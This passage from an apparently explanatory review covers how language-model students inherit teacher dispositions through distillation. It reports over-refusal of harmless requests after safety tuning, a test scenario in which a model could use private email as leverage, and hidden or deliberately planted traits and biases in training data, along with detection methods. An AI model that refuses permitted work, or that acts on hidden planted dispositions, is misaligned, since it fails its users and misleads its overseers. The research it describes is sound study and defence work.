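Later direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised harm avoidance but left a difference between the students of the two teachers. After DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers chosen for general safety, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 28.1% to 65.5%, while the student of the original teacher rose from 44.7% to 72.5%. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding figures after DPO were 39.3% and 52.1%. DPO on scenarios that resembled ManagerBench left a similar difference. Tuning on 5,000 written safety answers instead reduced harm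 avoidance to below 8% for all four students.

Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text and the teacher scores it. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 28.4% of the time after training with scores from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with scores from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. The gaps are smaller than with teacher-written answers, and Tang and Yen used a single, untuned set of training settings. But the result shows that a disposition can pass to a student even when the student wrote all the training text, and reading that text can't reveal the teacher's influence.

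Mixing answers from different teachers worked better than rewriting. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the same as with the original teacher alone. For Granite, three quarters of the training answers had to come from the original teacher. Mixing helps only if the other teacher doesn't share the disposition.

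### What a developer can check

The most direct precaution is to test the teacher before it writes or scores anything. Gisler and colleagues recommend this, along with recording where data came from, because filtering by content doesn't catch these traits. The tests should cover the dispositions that matter for the student's intended use. If the student will manage deliveries, for example, the teacher's tests should include choices between speed and safety as well as the usual science questions.

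The records should name every model that contributed, including rewriters and the scoring teachers in on-policy distillation, with their versions and system prompts. They should also go back more than one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a harmless trait through a chain of models in which each student taught the next. The trait's internal trace faded by only about 7% each time the chain doubled in length, and it could remain after the trait no longer showed in behaviour. This result comes from one trait in one model, but it suggests that testing only the latest teacher's behaviour could miss a trait inherited from an earlier one.

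A developer who doesn't know the teacher can still look for a hidden topic in the dataset as a whole. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared each answer with a clean model's answer to the same instruction. They calculated

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\phi(a_i) - \phi(c_i)\right)$$

where *a_i* is an answer in the suspect dataset, *c_i* is the clean answer, and φ turns a text into an embedding. The shared subject matter largely cancels out, and the average reveals a tendency too faint to see in any single answer. They then looked up the 20 nearest terms in a large vocabulary. For one dataset with a hidden bias towards Catholicism, the nearest words included "spirituality" and "contemplation".

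When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the teacher, the method found the right topic in 97% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. With other models' answers as the comparison, it found 57%, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, these results score 0.83 and 0.46. The method often identifies only a general subject, such as religion, and it can't tell whether a dataset favours or opposes it. Every test dataset also came entirely from one biased teacher, so a bias in a small part of a mixed dataset could be much harder to find. (People can also plant such biases deliberately, which makes a dataset of unknown origin riskier.)

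Other methods use a model's internals or search for a prompt that could explain the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes the data would cause are correlated with the teacher's steering vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a way to recover prompts that reveal the hidden effect before anyone trains a student. However, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that some hidden traits become detectable only after training, and that one behaviour went undetected in every audit it tried on the finished model.

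A developer who knows which trait to worry about can limit it during training. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, restricted how far the student could move along the direction associated with a trait. This reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss on the main task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, which requires knowing the system prompt that induced the trait in the teacher. The developer adds that prompt to the student's training examples, so that the student can associate the trait with the prompt instead of adopting it generally.

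The developer should also audit the finished student, because the same data can have little effect in one training set-up and a strong effect in another. The audit should use the system prompt that users will get, and compare the student with one trained in the same way on a different teacher's answers. It should include everyday requests as well as direct questions, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's animal in replies to ordinary requests. With LoRA, the developer can also inspect the weight changes. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait in nearly every student, without access to the training data, by translating these changes into the words they made more likely.

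## Does a student inherit its teacher's safety training?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware, and to avoid causing harm when they act, for example when planning routes for delivery vehicles. Some developers also try to teach the values behind both behaviors, so that a model can work out what to do in situations its training didn't cover.

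A student can inherit some parts of its teacher's safety training without the others. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen's teachers passed on their attitude to injuring people but had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Tuning the same students on written safety answers made them accept more risk to people. A developer therefore can't use a refusal test to predict how a student will behave when given tools.

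The result also depends on whether the student has already been instruction-tuned. A base model rarely refuses requests, so it has to learn refusals from the teacher's text or from later training. An instruction-tuned student already refuses some requests, and training it on a teacher's answers can make it refuse less often, even if every answer is harmless.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

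Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safety training. They tuned two models that refused most harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used GPT-4 to rate the models' replies to 330 harmful instructions. After tuning on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16% for Llama and from 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

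Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or the new training may favour helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Nearly every Alpaca answer does what the instruction asks, so a model can lower its loss by becoming more willing to comply with any request. Higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage to safety.

An obvious remedy is to include refusals in the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and tuned base models on the mixture. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer and hardly changed their scores on standard tests. A student can thus learn to refuse quite easily from a teacher's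 text if that text includes refusals.

With too many safety examples, however, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. They had apparently learned to react partly to a request's wording. Adding harmless requests with alarming words to the training data, each with a helpful answer, should make wording a less useful cue.

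### Broad knowledge passes more easily than a rare refusal

Most teacher-written datasets are not designed to teach safety, and many contain few harmful requests. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested which of a teacher's traits a student picks up from such data. They trained some teachers on questions from GPQA, the science test, or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to give them extra knowledge. They trained other teachers to refuse any request that met a rare condition and to behave normally otherwise.

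The teachers then produced either number sequences or answers to ordinary instructions. Some students trained on the text, while others learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. The four students were two Qwen and two Gemma models, each from the same family as its teacher. The table gives their averages.

| Training data | Change in GPQA score (points) | Refusals when the rare condition applied |
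|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text only | +3.2 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary answers, text only | +4.8 | 1.1% |
| Numbers, with probabilities | +1.9 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary answers, with probabilities | +4.8 | 57.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues tried four conditions for refusal, and the figures here are for the one where students picked up the refusals most. When that condition applied, the teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time. Students trained on text alone refused 1.1% of the time, close to the 0.75% of the untrained models. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary answers refused much more often, from 19% for the smallest Qwen student to 85.5% for the larger Gemma one.

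The evidence about knowledge is weaker than the table suggests. The GPQA version used has only 198 questions, so a gain of 3.2 points is about six questions. One student gained 3.5 points after training on the specially trained teacher's numbers, but it also gained 2.0 points after training on an unmodified teacher's. ARC-Challenge gives better evidence for the smallest Qwen student, which scored 56.3% with the specially trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% with the unmodified teacher's. The Gemma students' ARC-Challenge scores hardly changed, but their teacher hadn't improved on it either.

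Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's output each property affects. Extra knowledge shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly in many places, so even unrelated text carries some trace of it. A conditional refusal leaves the output almost unchanged until the condition is met. If the condition occurs in one instruction in 100,000, a dataset of 10,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case.

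A teacher's token probabilities can show more of the effects of its training than its sampled text does. If training raises the chance that an answer opens with "I'm sorry" from one in a million to one in a thousand, a sample of the teacher's text will rarely show the change. A student trained to match the teacher's whole distribution is trained on that change at every answer.

The study did not test ordinary safety refusals. A model should give these only when a request is harmful, so, as with the planted refusals, a student has little chance to learn them from text about coding or cookery. But developers train models to refuse many kinds of request, which may affect the rest of their output more than a single planted rule does. The closest real example in the earlier evidence is DeepSeek-R1, whose refusals on Chinese political topics hardly appeared in its students until researchers added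 some to the training data.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on its Claude models' outputs without permission. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
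|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic also argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies use to stop people from developing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It argued that releasing the models' weights would spread the danger further.

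Anthropic explained how it identified the companies it accused, but gave no test to support its claim that safeguards were lost. It identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's published product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this because the underlying records aren't public. Anthropic did not compare a distilled model's refusals with Claude's, or with those of a similar model trained without Claude's text.

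The claim is still plausible for refusals. The companies could obtain only text, and Mansurov's text-trained students learned almost none of their teachers' conditional refusals. According to Anthropic, the requests also concentrated on a few valuable skills, and Claude has little reason to refuse a request to analyse data or fix a program. A developer who collects refusals may discard them as failed answers, as *WizardLM*'s filter did with short replies containing "sorry". Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as programs that screen requests before it replies, so a student could not learn them from the model's answers.

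A student may still pick up Claude's other dispositions. *Imprinting* found that a student could acquire its teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers to science questions, even when the two models came from different families. Nobody has published a comparable test with Claude as the teacher. The developer's choice of prompts also affects what a student learns, so text written by Claude could teach it a behaviour that the developer chose. For example, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions that would avoid censorship. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer users away from those subjects.

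Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that distilled models have in practice been released without safeguards to match their abilities, and gives the Chinese company Zhipu as an example. This claim is about what developers release, whereas the February statement was about what a student retains. A company can add its own safety training to a distilled model or leave it out, so a weak refusal score would show that a model is unsafe, but not that distillation made it so. Anthropic also reports that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

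The US government took up the accusation in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

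The dates printed in the advisory can't all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The advisory also recommends that US companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. This could make the companies' models harder to copy, but it would also put faults in the students' training data that the students' developers might not notice.

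China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too. The Chinese companies themselves have said less. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the largest campaign yet, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

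Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a related claim, alleging that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied in July that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

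The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a late round of tuning, which can take days or less. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that the agencies repeated the allegation about Fable and K3 in September, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later that month. According to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, independent researchers had already objected that the evidence about K3 was lacking.

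Even if the allegations about copying are true, they don't show how much danger copying adds. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask this question before they restrict models further. Researchers could partly answer it by training two copies of a base model on the same instructions, one with Claude's answers and one with another teacher's, then testing refusals and harmful actions separately. They would need to run the tests both before and after adding ordinary safety training, which may remove most of the difference between the copies.

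### Teaching values on purpose

Developers can also create data specifically to teach values. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds on older Claude models. One set trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Other data consisted of stories in which AIs behaved well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. For comparison, they also trained on cases resembling one of their tests, in which the model itself faced a fictional dilemma and could misbehave.

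Training on examples in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma reduced misbehaviour on that test to about zero, even though the model never faced the dilemma itself in those examples. The constitution documents and the stories also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score too, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits of the model's behaviour.

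Suppose a test gives a model access to a company's email and an opportunity to use a private message as leverage. A student trained on a thousand similar scenarios can do well by learning to leave private messages alone, but that rule doesn't help when the student is choosing delivery routes. Good advice to a nurse about whether to report a colleague's mistake has to explain whose interests matter and why. From such advice, the student may learn a way of weighing interests that it can use in unrelated tasks. Varied tasks gave the models in the string-rewriting experiments the same benefit.

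The comparison also shows the risk of judging safety training by one test. A developer who used only the fictional dilemmas would have rated both approaches as successful, because the difference appeared only in the audits. These experiments used Anthropic's own older models, so it is still unclear how well the same data would work on a small student that is less able to reason about principles.

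Another approach puts the principles in the teacher's prompt. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, but gave only the teacher a written safety constitution in its prompt. They used on-policy distillation with reverse KL to train the student to follow the constitution without having it in its prompt.

The first experiment used Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images as well as text, and about 9,000 examples. Most were about safety, but some were general tasks and 300 were requests intended to discourage needless refusals. The table compares the results with those of two alternatives. The first two columns are win rates against the original model, whose score is 50 by definition. The last two are percentages from a separate test, VLGuard.

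| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Safe replies | Compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Constitution, reverse KL | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| Constitution, some forward KL added | 50.8 | 45.9 | 73.9 | 95.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 51.8 |

Distillation with the constitution made the model safer but much less helpful. Its answers became shorter and more alike. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and warned that many are abusive. The distilled model began by saying it couldn't help, even though explaining the methods would harm nobody. Reinforcement learning kept the helpfulness win rate up but made the model refuse nearly half of the safe requests on VLGuard. Someone looking at a single score could again have missed the problem.

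Wen and colleagues trace the loss to the teacher. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher wrote shorter and more cautious answers, and reverse KL penalised the student for anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain preserved more variety but removed most of the gain in safety.

They describe the effect with a simplified model in which an answer has a position along two directions, one for how expressive it is and one for how close it comes to being unsafe. Training pushes the answer back whenever its position *s* on the second direction passes a limit *s*₀. The resulting change in expressiveness is roughly

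$$v_H \approx \frac{\rho \beta \eta}{1 - \rho^2} \max(0, s - s_0)$$

where β and η set the strength of the push and ρ measures how far the two directions are linked. If ρ is 0, the push leaves expressiveness alone. If ρ is −0.5, each unit of push towards safety takes away about 0.67 units of expressiveness. The formula shows how a safety rule could shorten answers that it was never meant to affect, but it doesn't establish that real models have such a ρ.

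To remedy this, Wen and colleagues tune the teacher before distillation on a mixture of answers that follow the constitution and answers chosen to keep it expressive, so that it no longer becomes terse when the constitution is in its prompt. The teacher then scores the student's answers as before. They report that, across three models and 12 tests, this gave better safety and helpfulness than the other methods they tried, with less loss of general reasoning ability. The 4-billion-parameter student had a higher safety win rate than a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and was about as helpful.
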